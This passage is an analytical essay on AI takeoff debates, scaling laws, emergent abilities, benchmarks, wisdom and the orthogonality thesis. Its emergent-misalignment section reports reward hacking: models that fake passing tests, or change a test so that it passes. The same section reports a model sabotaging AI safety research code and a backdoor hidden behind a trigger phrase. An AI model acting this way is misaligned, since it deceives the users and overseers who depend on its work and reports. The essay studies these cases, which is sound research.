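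Some of the evidence is hard for the theory to explain. After a year of practice, chimpanzees remembered the positions of five briefly flashed numerals about as well as people did. If holding four items were enough for analogies, these chimpanzees should have been able to make them. Cantlon and Piantadosi could answer that one highly practised memory task doesn't measure how well a mind shares information among all its systems. They also admit that capacity is difficult to measure directly and that researchers have yet to test whether it *causes* the differences. Until they do, it will be hard to tell whether a chimpanzee lacks capacity or a way of representing roles.

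Penn and colleagues describe the difference between human and animal minds as a matter of how closely a mind approximates a system of symbols, and Cantlon and Piantadosi hold that differences in degree yield differences in kind. They disagree on a narrower question, whether evolution added a new component or only pushed an old capacity past a threshold.

### What the apes imply for AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sees human evolution as a warning about AI. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he argued that evolution got from ape-like minds to ours without enormously larger brains or an enormous amount of time. People have since been to the Moon, although our ancestors never had to design a rocket to survive. He concludes that general intelligence has a core that, once in place, works on problems very unlike those that produced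 it. If so, a modest improvement might turn a weak AI into a very powerful one.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that chimpanzees are bad at technology because evolution wasn't selecting for it. Once evolution began selecting for the relevant abilities, they improved quickly. AI developers, however, try to make every model useful, so he expects someone to build and sell a slightly worse AI before anyone builds one that transforms the world. He predicted that the world economy will double in some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be faster than the world economy has ever grown.

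The dispute depends on what evolution was selecting for and how closely AI development resembles that process. Yudkowsky could answer that developers, like evolution, don't directly select for general intelligence. They reward a network for predicting text or solving set problems, and whatever produces those results may also work on other tasks.

Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) describes biologist Joseph Henrich's view that human brilliance comes from sharing information across communities and generations. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old and farming about 12,000, and brains did not grow in between. Most of the visible jump in what people can do therefore happened without brain growth, though it may have required a brain that could already take in culture.

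In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope argued against Yudkowsky's side that AI shouldn't be expected to repeat the human leap in ability. For most of evolution, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Human culture removed that obstacle, and Pope argued that AI training doesn't have it. Language models begin with a large part of human culture in their training data. But they still lose most of what they learn in conversations after training, and removing that limit might produce a similar but smaller leap.

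Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find forecasts on which they clearly disagreed. One they did find concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Christiano put the chance that an AI would achieve a gold-medal score by 2025 at about 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores. This result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of only about two, and progress can be faster than expected without coming in a jump.

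### How a model's error falls as it grows

Researchers can train neural networks of many sizes, though they can't rerun human evolution with slightly larger brains. Lupyan and colleagues (2026), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, point out that language models learn language even though they are general pattern learners without specialised machinery for it. This suggests that a general learner with enough capacity and data doesn't need a built-in grammar, although human brains may still have one.

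Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the average error in predicting text depends on a model's size. The error, or loss, is the average of −log *p* used in training. When data and computing power weren't the limiting factor, they found

*L*(*N*) = (*N*₀ / *N*)^α, with α ≈ 0.076,

where *N* is the number of weights and *N*₀ is a constant. Doubling *N* multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, so each doubling lowers the loss by about 5%. Halving the loss would take a model about 9,000 times as large.

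Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a formula that also includes the amount of training data, *D*:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^0.34 + *B* / *D*^0.28.

*E*, about 1.69, is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict exactly what people will write. Doubling the model's size cuts the middle term by about 21%. But for a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion fragments of text, that term is only about 0.08 of a total of 1.94, so the total falls by less than 1%. Later researchers have disputed the exact constants, but the broad pattern of smooth, diminishing returns has held across a very wide range of sizes.

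A model's average loss can fall smoothly even when one of its abilities changes suddenly. Suppose one fragment of text in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model gives the right answer jumps from 1% to 99%. The loss on those fragments falls from about 4.6 to 0.01, but the average over all text falls by less than 0.0005, so the loss curve looks as smooth as before even though the model has learned arithmetic.

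### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extending the trend from the smaller models. Arithmetic was a common example. The full GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, added three-digit numbers correctly about 80% of the time, while the next largest version, with 13 billion, was correct less than 10% of the time.

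*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the models. If a task has 50 steps that must all be right, and errors are independent, a model that gets each step right with probability *p* succeeds with probability *p*^50.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of getting all 50 steps right |
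|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 60% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

As accuracy per step rises from 90% to 99%, a model goes from almost never completing the whole task to completing it more often than not. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two measures. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option highest. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums, performance improved smoothly with size. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough measure.

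This is strong evidence that a score can rise suddenly without a sudden change in the model, but it doesn't show that sudden changes never happen. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that performance on some tests stayed near chance until a model's loss fell below a certain level, and then improved, even with measures that gave partial credit.

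In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained small networks repeatedly from different random starting points. At some sizes, some runs learned a task well while others barely learned it. Larger networks were more likely to succeed, so the odds of acquiring the ability changed gradually with size, even though an individual network might either have it or lack it.

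Some changes inside networks are also abrupt. Olsson and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it last time. In their models, it formed during a short stretch of training, just as the models became much better at using earlier parts of a text. Grokking, the sudden move from memorised examples to a general rule, is similar. In both cases, ordinary training builds what amounts to a new component that no engineer designed. But both happen while a single network is being trained, so they don't show that the best available model will become much more capable from one release to the next.

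### When an all-or-nothing score is the right one

A jump that depends on the measure can still matter, because real outcomes are often all-or-nothing. A burglar who opens nine of the ten locks between him and a safe gets no money. A customer won't pay for a program that is 98% correct if the remaining 2% stops it from running. If a catastrophe required an AI to complete 50 difficult steps, the risk would depend on its chance of completing all of them, which is the number in the right-hand column.

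The measure also affects how much warning people have. At 80% accuracy per step, a model would finish a 50-step task about once in 70,000 attempts, so counting only finished tasks would show no progress. Tracking accuracy on each step could help people anticipate the rise in finished tasks, but they would still need to know which steps matter, and a new method might need only ten of them.

The formula treats every error as final, but a model that monitors its own work can correct some of them. Suppose it gets 95% of steps right and detects and repairs four out of five mistakes. Its effective accuracy rises to 99%, and its chance of finishing the task from about 8% to 60%. Better self-monitoring could therefore greatly increase what an agent can do, even if its understanding of the task stayed the same. This makes Herd's worry about a small gap in metacognitive skills more plausible, although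 the calculation assumes that the repairs introduce no new errors.

### A steady index and a sudden score

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into a single number for each model. In simplified form, it assumes that a model with capability *C* gets a share *s* of a test right according to

*s* = σ(*a*(*C* − *D*)),

where *D* is the test's difficulty, *a* measures how sharply the test separates models, and σ is the same S-shaped function that appears in the training of reward models. A computer chooses the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the results together.

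*AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an analysis by Epoch AI, finds that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, close to that pace. Growth has therefore sped up, but with no obvious jump. METR's time horizons, another measure of the best models, have also mostly risen steadily.

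An index can rise steadily while scores on individual tests jump. Suppose a test has *D* = 160 and *a* = 0.3. A model with a capability of 145 would score about 1%, one with 160 would score 50%, and one with 175 would score 99%. If the best model's capability rose 15 points a year, the top score would climb from 1% to 99% in two years, much as happened on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

For the same reason, the index can't prove that intelligence itself grows steadily. Its scale comes from the formula, and stretching the scale at one end would turn the straight line into a curve. The index also follows whichever model is best at the time, so a leap by one company may not show if it only catches up with another. A single number also hides how uneven these systems' abilities are. According to an essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on AIME,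 a hard American mathematics contest, but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders.

### Skill and the ability to learn

François Chollet, an AI researcher, would object that the index measures the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he distinguished skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A chess program can beat every human player and be unable to learn draughts. Developers can buy skill by building in knowledge or supplying vast amounts of practice, so skill alone says little about intelligence. Without its weightings, Chollet's measure is roughly the average, over many tasks, of

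generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has seen before. Priors are what the system knows before it starts, and experience is the practice it gets. If two systems with the same priors learn to play a game equally well, but one needed 10 rounds of practice and the other 10,000, the first is far more intelligent in this sense. By this standard, the six-year-olds who took 96 trials to learn the odd-one-out rule did much better than the chimpanzees who took 2,208, though the two groups surely had different priors.

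Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning is closer than a skill score to what Bostrom and Yudkowsky mean by generality, since their example is a human who can learn to build both hives and dams. But the definition leaves out much that matters for danger. A system that learned inefficiently, from an enormous amount of practice, could still be very good at breaking into computers.

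ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation that Chollet co-founded, tries to measure learning more directly. A system is put into small games without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score takes into account how many actions the system needs compared with people, who can solve all the games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score among leading models at the test's release in March, 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September.

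That looks less like a jump if we convert the scores to odds. A score of 0.5% is odds of 1 to 199, 30.16% is about 1 to 2.3, and 62.7% is about 1.7 to 1. The odds roughly tripled each month from March to July and again from July to September, so the three results lie close to a straight line on a log-odds scale, which suits an S-shaped curve. But three results from different models can't establish a trend, and they wouldn't reveal a threshold between March and July.

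The scores also depend on the harness, the software around the model. The 62.7% score comes from the foundation's Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation also reported a score of 99.9% on the same day with a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. Changing the harness added about 37 points without any change to the model's weights.

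It is hard to say how much of the rise since March reflects more efficient learning. Because the test games are secret, developers cannot train a model on them, but they can still train it on thousands of similar games. Under Chollet's formula, that training adds to the model's priors. A model trained to explore unfamiliar games may explore the next one well without being better at learning, say, an unfamiliar trade.

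The Epoch index covers a wider range of tasks but gives little information about how the models acquired their skills. Its steady rise fits Christiano's expectation that a slightly worse system will come before each better one. Yudkowsky's core of general intelligence could still exist, since the index would show a jump only after it happened. Our ancestors' brains also grew fairly gradually over about two million years, and a chart of their size would not have predicted writing or spaceflight.

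## Whether wisdom follows from intelligence

Humans learned to write and to build spaceships, but they also built nuclear weapons, so general intelligence doesn't guarantee good judgment about how to use it. If sapience includes wisdom, as its Latin root suggests, it matters whether a system becomes wiser as it becomes more intelligent. The answer depends on whether wisdom requires good aims or only good reasoning about difficult choices.

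### Problems without a calculable answer

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, define wisdom as a set of strategies for intractable problems, which analytic techniques such as optimisation can't solve. Some problems are intractable because the values at stake have no common scale, as when siblings have to weigh money against their relationship. In other cases nobody can list the possible outcomes, or the situation is far outside anyone's experience. A choice may also change what the person wants, as having a child often does. Occasionally a problem has a best answer, but calculating it would take more computing power than anyone has.

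People handle such problems with what the paper calls object-level strategies, which suggest what to do. Many are rules of thumb, such as "avoid the worst case". Others involve working out a story of how the situation arose and how it may unfold, or using a formal procedure such as a medical risk score. A rule that uses only a few facts can beat a more complex analysis in a new situation, because the complex analysis may have been fitted to coincidences in past cases. But rules of thumb conflict with one another, as "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" do.

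Metacognitive strategies manage object-level strategies. They help a person find missing information, choose between conflicting rules, and check whether the resulting action makes sense. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because he knows more about a patient's history. Two sensible rules conflict, "trust your own judgment" and "trust people who know". Daphne first recognises that she doesn't understand the patient's symptoms, which takes intellectual humility. She then asks her colleague for his view and considers whether something unusual about this patient makes his expertise less relevant. She decides that it doesn't, and defers to him.

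Another cardiologist who knew exactly as much about hearts might have trusted her own judgment and treated the patient wrongly. In that sense, Daphne's wisdom differs from her understanding of medicine. But a first-year student couldn't have done what she did, because it takes a lot of medical knowledge to notice that the symptoms don't fit and to judge whether the colleague's explanation fits them. On this account, wisdom requires understanding of the problem, some understanding of one's own limits, and the habit of acting on both.

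### Why AI's wisdom may lag behind

Johnson and colleagues think AI systems have become smarter without becoming correspondingly wiser. They grant that language models have rudimentary metacognition. Models can sort mathematical problems by the method needed to solve them, and on easier problems they can tell whether a step went in the right direction. They also do well on tests of how to behave in fairly unambiguous situations. But they often make up an answer instead of admitting ignorance, and they are poor judges of their own goals, their own abilities and the strength of their evidence.

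The conclusion is stronger than this evidence supports. Much of the evidence comes from studies published in 2024 and 2025, on models that developers have since replaced. Most of it also concerns how well a model monitors its own knowledge. The paper distinguishes this monitoring from *perspectival* metacognition, which it considers central to wisdom and which means weighing several partly incompatible points of view when none is simply correct. A model could be badly calibrated about dates and still give balanced advice to a quarrelling family, or the other way round.

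The drop in self-checking that Li and colleagues found on open-ended problems is more relevant, since those are the problems where wisdom is supposed to help. Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, add that self-correction in models remains fragile and often depends on prompts, separate verifiers or other scaffolding. Daphne, by contrast, doubted herself without being prompted. But Grossmann and Karimi also co-wrote the paper on wise machines, so their assessment isn't independent.

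One proposed cause of the lag is that developers usually train a model by rewarding its output rather than the reasoning behind it, and an output can please a human judge for the wrong reasons. A model might learn to add "I could be mistaken" to its answers because raters like modesty, without getting better at noticing when it is mistaken. Johnson and colleagues suggest asking the model for both its strategy and its answer, and rewarding it only when both are right.

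They also consider a more pessimistic explanation, that the design of current models rules out human-level metacognition, just as no amount of exposure to language will make a squirrel talk. While a language model computes each fragment of text, later layers of the network send nothing back to earlier ones. This explanation seems less convincing. They concede that models plan ahead to some degree, for instance when choosing a rhyme. And a model that writes out its reasoning receives its earlier thoughts as input, so it can reconsider them.

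All of this is hard to test directly. A good test has to describe a situation in enough detail for context to matter, and assess the reasoning as well as the decision. Johnson and colleagues propose giving models new versions of the dilemmas that psychologists use with people, and dilemmas that an AI agent might face itself, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. Existing tests of metacognition in models mostly measure calibration.

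*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) is a broader test of a related ability. It uses questionnaires, tests and games to assess individual, interpersonal and societal rationality, and it examines the influence of model size. But someone can play a game rationally without asking whether it is worth playing, so a rationality score doesn't measure wisdom. Liu and colleagues found that larger models generally monitor themselves better, but self-monitoring is only one part of wisdom. Whether larger models also reason more wisely is still an open question.

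A high score would be hard to interpret anyway, because models are trained on a lot of good advice, presumably including the psychologists' own descriptions of a wise answer. The Potemkin study found that models could define a concept correctly and then fail to apply it, and the same could easily happen with intellectual humility.

### What psychologists have measured in people

Psychologists measure wisdom in two main ways. In a performance test, people think aloud about a difficult situation and raters score what they say. In the best known, the Berlin wisdom paradigm, people say what one should consider and do if a 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away. Raters look for knowledge about life and how to deal with it, awareness of context, tolerance of other people's values, and recognition of uncertainty. In a self-report questionnaire, people rate how well statements such as "I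 have overcome many painful events in my life" describe them.

*Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2023) combined 56 correlations between wisdom and intelligence from 17 samples of people. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together in perfect proportion, and 0 would mean no such relation.

| Measure of wisdom | Correlation with intelligence | 95% confidence interval |
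|---|---|---|
| All measures | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.17 |
| All performance tests | 0.15 | 0.09 to 0.21 |
| Berlin wisdom paradigm | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.28 |
| Grossmann's wise reasoning test | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.11 |
| All self-report questionnaires | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |

These are small numbers. Suppose we pick two people at random and ask how often the more intelligent one is also the wiser one. If both scores follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, the probability is

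1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π,

where *r* is the correlation. For performance tests it comes to about 55%, and for the Berlin test to about 57%. Tossing a coin would give 50%.

Wisdom correlated more strongly with crystallised intelligence (0.21), which covers vocabulary and acquired knowledge, than with fluid intelligence (0.07), the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. This may partly be because the Berlin test gives credit for knowledge about life, and because articulate people may sound wiser to raters. Language models have vast knowledge and are articulate, so they could do well on such a test for reasons that have little to do with judgment.

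The near-zero link between self-reported wisdom and intelligence deserves less weight, because it could be due to flaws in the questionnaires. Wise people should be aware of their limitations and may rate themselves modestly, while foolish people may not notice theirs. Some questionnaires also partly measure the wish to look good. Scores on the Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale correlated at 0.27 with measures of that wish, compared with only 0.01 for the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, which asks people to recall a particular conflict with a friend and what they did during it.

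Even the performance tests leave some doubt about how weak the link is. Correlations between different measures of wisdom usually range from 0.2 to 0.4, which is low for instruments that supposedly measure the same thing. *How to measure wisdom* compares several popular measures and finds that each rests on a different theory of wisdom, and that these theories differ widely. Measurement error also pulls correlations towards zero. If only 70% of the variation in each score were real, the observed correlation of 0.15 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.15 / 0.7, or about 0.21, which is still weak.

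These studies are evidence against the idea that extra intelligence reliably brings wisdom, at least in people. They cover only humans, mostly in Western countries, and can't show whether wisdom requires a minimum of intelligence, as seems likely, or what would happen far above the human range.

### Does a wise being need good aims?

In 2019, a task force of wisdom researchers agreed on a common model that defines wisdom as morally grounded reasoning and problem-solving. According to Dong and colleagues, a wise person in this model wants to balance her own interests with those of others, to pursue the truth, and to recognise the humanity she shares with people outside her own group. On this definition, a fraudster isn't wise, even if he reads his victims well and plans carefully for things to go wrong.

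The definition of wisdom as strategies for intractable problems is more permissive. Johnson and colleagues give the example of Ron, a political consultant who imagines that his candidate has already lost the election and asks what might have caused it. This is a good way to think about an uncertain future, but Ron uses it to win, and it would work just as well for a candidate who should lose. The paper also lists balancing viewpoints among a wise person's skills, but a negotiator can recognise everyone's interests perfectly and then use them as leverage.

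Johnson and colleagues know that most theories of wisdom include concern for the common good. They suggest the two might be connected because putting the common good first may be the most effective policy even for a selfish agent, if it deals with the same partners repeatedly or has a reputation to protect.

A simple game shows when this works. Two partners each gain 3 in every round when both cooperate. One can cheat and gain 5 in that round, but the other then stops cooperating, and each gains only 1 per round after that. If *q* is the chance of another round, cooperating is worth 3 / (1 − *q*) on average and cheating is worth 5 + *q* / (1 − *q*). Cooperating is at least as good if *q* is 1/2 or more. So a selfish but far-sighted partner behaves well as long as the relationship is likely to last.

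The result depends on what happens after one agent cheats. If the cheater is strong enough to keep gaining 3 per round without the other's cooperation, cheating is the better strategy at every value of *q*. Intelligence can make an agent more far-sighted, which favours cooperation, but it can also make the agent less dependent on its partners, which removes the reason to cooperate. The argument therefore offers some reassurance about AI systems that need people, but little about others.

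The evidence from people is mixed. Johnson and colleagues cite findings that people who reason wisely are more cooperative and more responsive to others. But Dong and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.04) between performance tests of wisdom and agreeableness, the personality trait closest to kindness. They were surprised to find no reliable relation with narcissism either, though only four samples had measured it. The agreeableness result doesn't prove that wise reasoning and good aims are unrelated, because people usually rate their own agreeableness, and someone can be cooperative without being easy-going.

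Glück and Weststrate (2022), in *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*, offer a model that would explain such weak relations. They divide wisdom into cognitive components, such as knowledge and metacognition, and noncognitive ones, such as concern for others, an exploratory attitude and control over one's emotions. The noncognitive components determine how much the cognitive ones contribute to wise behaviour. Daphne's medical knowledge, for example, helps her patient only if she cares more about the patient than about looking infallible. If this is right, improving a system's knowledge and reasoning without changing its noncognitive components could leave its behaviour no wiser.

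### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom went further in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, which is a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His well-known illustration is a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns the Earth into paperclips.

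The standard picture of rational choice makes the thesis plausible. An agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected value,

Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*),

where *P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if it does *a*, and *U*(*o*) is how much it values that outcome. Better understanding of the world improves *P*. Nothing in the formula makes *U* change with it. A programmer could even reverse the sign of *U*, and the same knowledge would then serve the opposite aim, as a doctor's knowledge of poisons can be used to treat people or to kill them.

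The words "more or less" cover some exceptions. A thermostat can't have the goal of reforming the tax system, because it can't represent taxes. The thesis is also only about what is possible. It doesn't predict which goals an AI will have. Someone could accept it and still expect developers to produce well-meaning systems, but they couldn't rely on intelligence alone to supply the good intentions.

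Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. Their paper, *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality: Can we have it both ways?*, breaks the usual argument into two premises. The first is that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They argue that the first premise needs *general* intelligence, the kind people have, which includes the ability to reflect on whether one's goals are worth pursuing. The second is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, which takes the goal as given. If the premises use different senses of "intelligence", the conclusion doesn't follow.

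A machine clever enough to outwit all of humanity should be clever enough to ask why it is making paperclips. If it can't ask, it lacks an ability that every adult has, and we may doubt that it would outwit us. Müller and Cannon still accept that a merely instrumental system could do great damage if people design or use it badly.

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in 2021 that the argument for AI risk survives. The most direct defence is that a machine can be able to question its goal without having a reason to give it up. The paperclip machine could read all of moral philosophy and understand the question. But to decide whether to change its goal, it has to evaluate the change by some standard, and if its only standard is the number of paperclips, it will reject any change that leads to fewer. People do revise their deepest aims after reflection, but they usually start with many competing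 aims, so one can serve as a reason against another.

People might also lose control of an AI that lacks the full human kind of generality. Planning, persuasion, programming and scientific research are all ways of finding means to ends, and a system that surpassed people at all of them might be hard to stop even if it never reflected on its purpose. Müller and Cannon's distinction is still useful because it shows that someone who cites orthogonality has to argue separately that instrumental intelligence is enough for danger, and can't infer this from the word "superintelligence".

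### Would full moral understanding motivate?

A much older objection comes from Socrates, who held in Plato's *Protagoras* that nobody knowingly does wrong. In modern terms, if someone fully understood that an action would cause terrible suffering for no good reason, that understanding would motivate them not to do it. If moral truths exist and a superintelligence understands everything, it will understand those truths and act on them.

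Bostrom answers that even if this is true of fully rational agents, an agent can be highly intelligent in his sense without being fully rational. His example is a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain like anyone else, unless it will come on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considers him irrational, but the man could still be intelligent in Bostrom's sense, since he might plan his weeks superbly and predict exactly how much each Tuesday will hurt.

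Defenders of the older view can say that he doesn't really grasp how bad the agony will be. They may say the same of people with psychopathic traits, who can often state moral rules correctly but aren't moved by them. This reply has some force, because perhaps nobody can fully understand what is bad about pain without having felt it. But the disagreement then becomes one about what "understand" means. In the thin sense, understanding morality is being able to answer new questions about it, such as whether an excuse makes a broken promise less serious. A cold but observant person can do that, and so can a language model. If full understanding also requires being moved by what one understands, then it brings good motives by definition, but we still have to ask whether a system that gets better at answering moral questions will ever reach it.

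Whether greater intelligence brings wisdom depends on the same choice of definition. If wisdom is only skill with intractable problems, greater intelligence might bring much of it, since recognising one's ignorance and consulting others are useful for almost any aim, including bad ones. An AI that was wise in this sense could be more dangerous than a foolish one. If wisdom includes good aims, neither the evidence from people nor the philosophical arguments give good reason to think that intelligence alone will supply them.

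### Emergent misalignment

Experiments on language models show that a model's apparent values can change easily while most of its abilities remain. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o, a capable and generally well-behaved model, on about 6,000 examples of code. In each, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning it. None of the examples discussed ethics, people or AI.

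The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had a second language model judge the answers. On eight selected questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, whereas the original GPT-4o never did. The misaligned answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans and dangerous advice to a user who was merely bored. On a wider set of questions written in advance, the rate was roughly 6%.

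Two control experiments help explain this. A model trained on secure code didn't become misaligned, and neither did one trained on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had requested it for a computer security class. So the misalignment seems to have come from what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it, namely that it was willing to harm an unsuspecting user, rather than from the code itself. The team also trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared. This model seemed harmless without the trigger, so ordinary testing could have missed the problem.

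Other researchers obtained the effect without code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and 99% of the answers were coherent. The models still gave sensible, relevant replies, many of them harmful, which counts against the explanation that narrow training had simply broken the models and made them say strange things.

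Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI examined affected versions of GPT-4o with sparse autoencoders, the method used to find the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude. They found a feature associated with morally dubious characters in the training text. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

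Anthropic researchers observed a similar effect in a more realistic setting in 2025. Their model learned to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by making a test report success when the program didn't work, and as it did, it also became misaligned in other ways. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in about 12% of cases. If the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misalignment disappeared. As with the computer security class, the wider misalignment depended more on what the behaviour meant than on the behaviour itself.

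These experiments support a modest version of Bostrom's thesis. After brief training, a model that can explain why enslaving people is wrong can recommend enslaving them, without losing moral knowledge. Something other than understanding evidently made GPT-4o behave well at first, since a small amount of training removed the good behaviour but left most of the understanding.

They also count against the stronger claim that abilities and values vary independently in the systems people actually build. A programmer can change one value in the formula for rational choice and leave the rest alone, but training these models on one bad habit changed many apparent values at once, probably because the habits of harmful characters occur together in human writing. This could be good news, since the effects of training on one good habit might spread in the same way.

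It is less clear that the experiments concern goals at all. The model in the first study still gave acceptable answers to the selected questions about 80% of the time. An agent with a settled wish to enslave humanity wouldn't behave that way unless it was hiding the wish. The training may instead have made a villainous character more likely to appear in the model's answers. Most of the tests also required only written answers. A chatbot that praises tyranny in one answer out of five has no plan to bring it about. Explaining what would make a system more than a writer of such answers requires an account of agency.

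## What makes a system an agent, and whether understanding can exist without agency

A chatbot that merely praises tyranny and an agent trying to bring it about could write the same sentence. To tell them apart, we have to know whether the system wrote it in order to cause some effect. That is hard to judge even for simple machines, and the main accounts of agency disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent.

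### The intentional stance

Dennett's account, developed at length in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), starts from prediction. We can predict what an alarm clock will do from its design, without knowing its physics. Knowing the design of a strong chess program helps little, because nobody can follow millions of calculations per move. But if we assume that the program knows the rules and wants to win, we can predict that it will take an undefended queen. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. He held that if the stance reliably predicts what a system does, there is no deeper fact about whether its goals are real.

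A thermostat barely qualifies as an agent. We can say that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is too cold, but describing the switch predicts the same behaviour more simply. The stance works better for a chatbot, which people can often predict by assuming that it wants to help, although several other goals, such as wanting the user's approval, would fit its replies about as well. For a coding agent, which writes and runs programs for its user, the stance also predicts how it will deal with obstacles. If we assume that it wants the tests to pass, we can predict that after a failure it will probably read the error message and try something else, and that it may change the test.

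### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A company that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would change the price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to it. The definition excludes things that produce a result only by accident, such as a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. If someone widened the pipe, the rock would stay as it is.

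Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90% and on the left otherwise. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it heads left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left, and the mouse has had enough trials to learn this. The two figures swap, and an agent that wants the cheese will head left. It should also change direction if the ice gets so bad that it usually slides the wrong way.

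Such experiments can also separate a goal from a means to it. If the mouse got the same amount of cheese wherever it ended up, changes to the ice would no longer affect its choice, because it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say much the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process adapts to the effects of actions, but the trained system usually doesn't because its weights no longer change.

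A chess program that searches ahead, for example, would play differently if a programmer changed its rules so that the first player to lose all their pieces wins. A network that picks moves without searching would keep playing ordinary chess until someone retrained it.

Language models are harder to classify, because their weights are fixed but they can respond to new information in their input. Suppose a walker tells a chatbot that he always does the opposite of what it recommends, then asks which of two mountain paths he should take. A system trying to get him home safely would recommend the dangerous path. If the chatbot recommends the safe one anyway, it is answering correctly but not steering him towards safety. A coding agent passes the test more clearly, because when a command for installing software stops working, it usually reads the error and finds another way to install it.

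When a person and a robot share the same goal, Kenton and colleagues' test attributes all their decisions to a single agent. This limits its use for AI assistants. If a programmer and a coding agent are fixing the same bug, the test could count them as one agent, and it wouldn't show whether the AI would have any goal without the programmer.

### Grading agency

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades a system from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions instead of giving a single verdict on whether it is an agent. Autonomy is how far the system can act without outside direction. Efficacy is how much it can affect its surroundings, with effects on the physical world counting for more than effects in simulations. Goal complexity ranges from one simple aim to many subgoals that the system has to balance and put in order. Generality is the range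 of tasks it can handle.

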